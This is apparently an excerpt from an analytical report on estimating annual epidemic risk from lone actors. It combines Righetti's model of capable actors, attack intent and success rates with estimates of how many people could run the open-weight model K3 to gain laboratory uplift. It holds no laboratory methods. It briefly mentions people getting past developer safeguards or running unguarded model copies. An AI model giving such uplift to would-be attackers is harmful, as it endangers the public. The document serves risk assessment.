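A count of capable actors says nothing about danger until the analyst multiplies it by how many would try and how often they would cause harm. In Righetti's model, the annual risk from one group is:

risk ≈ capable actors × share who try × chance of an epidemic

If 97,500 capable actors were all biologists with doctorates, Righetti's rates would give an annual risk of 0.59 percent. If they all came from the "everyone else" group, the risk would be 0.02 percent, thirty times lower. In the central estimate, biologists with doctorates are a fifth of the capable actors but account for about three quarters of the risk.

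The risk can also change while the number of capable actors stays the same. Righetti considered a further scenario in which AI helps identify more dangerous viruses. The number stays at 981,000, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

Intent and ability can also reinforce each other. When Righetti raised only the laboratory success rate of people with science bachelor's degrees, to 10 percent, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When Righetti raised only the rate at which they try, to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both rates pushed expected deaths above 100,000. If easier methods attract more attackers, an estimate that changes only ability will be too low.

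The share who would try is the hardest of these inputs to measure, because there are few past cases and governments may keep some of them secret. Test scores for AI models are even further from an estimate of risk than a count of capable people is. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines this gap in a review of biosecurity tests. An estimated 440,000 individuals could run K3, an open-weight model, at useful speed, but estimating the resulting risk would also require separate figures for intent and success in fraud, hacking and biology.

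### When a model supplies the missing skill

If a model can teach the biology, the number of people who can run it affects the number who can make a virus. Adding the 440,000 people who can run a model to the 89,000 who can make a virus gives the number who can do at least one of the two, with anyone who can do both counted twice. Most of the 440,000 couldn't make a virus even with help.

Multiplying the 440,000 by a success rate is no better. Righetti's scenario gives people with a bachelor's degree in science an 11 percent chance of succeeding in the laboratory, and 11 percent of 440,000 is 48,400. This treats software developers as a random sample of science graduates who can afford a laboratory. It also leaves out biologists who don't need a model and people who get help from a model that somebody else runs.

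The right question is how many of the people who could succeed with help can actually get it. If the same share of every group has access, the total is:

N = (1 − a) × N₀ + a × N₁

N₀ is the number capable without help, N₁ is the number who would be capable if everyone had help, and a is the share with access to a model that is good enough and willing to answer. With Righetti's figures and access for 10 percent of people:

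0.9 × 89,000 + 0.1 × 981,000 ≈ 178,000

The same formula gives an annual risk of 0.24 percent. Both results would be higher if access were more common among people who are skilled or want to do harm, and lower if it were less common.

For a closed model, the share of people with access is the share who can get past the developer's safeguards. For an open-weight model, it includes anyone who can run a copy without safeguards or find a host willing to serve one, and anyone with an accomplice who can do either. Righetti counts groups of up to five as lone wolves, so the person who makes the virus doesn't have to be the one who gets access to the model.

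The model's speed matters little here. The AI users in Active Site's trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day. If each answer took 1,000 tokens, a machine producing one token a second could write a day's answers in under six and a half hours, though a reasoning model might take several times longer. The relevant K3 estimate is therefore the 3.3 million individuals who could run it slowly. Even if all of them were among Righetti's 20 million people with science bachelor's degrees, they would be only about 17 percent of that group.

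The overlap shrinks further because each person or group must pay for both the model and the laboratory. The K3 estimate assumes $5,000 to run the model slowly in private, and Righetti assumes at least $10,000 for a laboratory. Someone with exactly $10,000 passes each test separately but can't pay for both, so an analyst would have to compare each person's or group's budget with the combined cost.

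The 981,000 figure also depends on a model raising laboratory success as much as in Righetti's scenario. The closed models of mid-2025 probably couldn't do that, and Active Site didn't test K3. Until someone runs a similar trial with a current open-weight model, analysts shouldn't treat the figure as an estimate of what K3 has already made possible.
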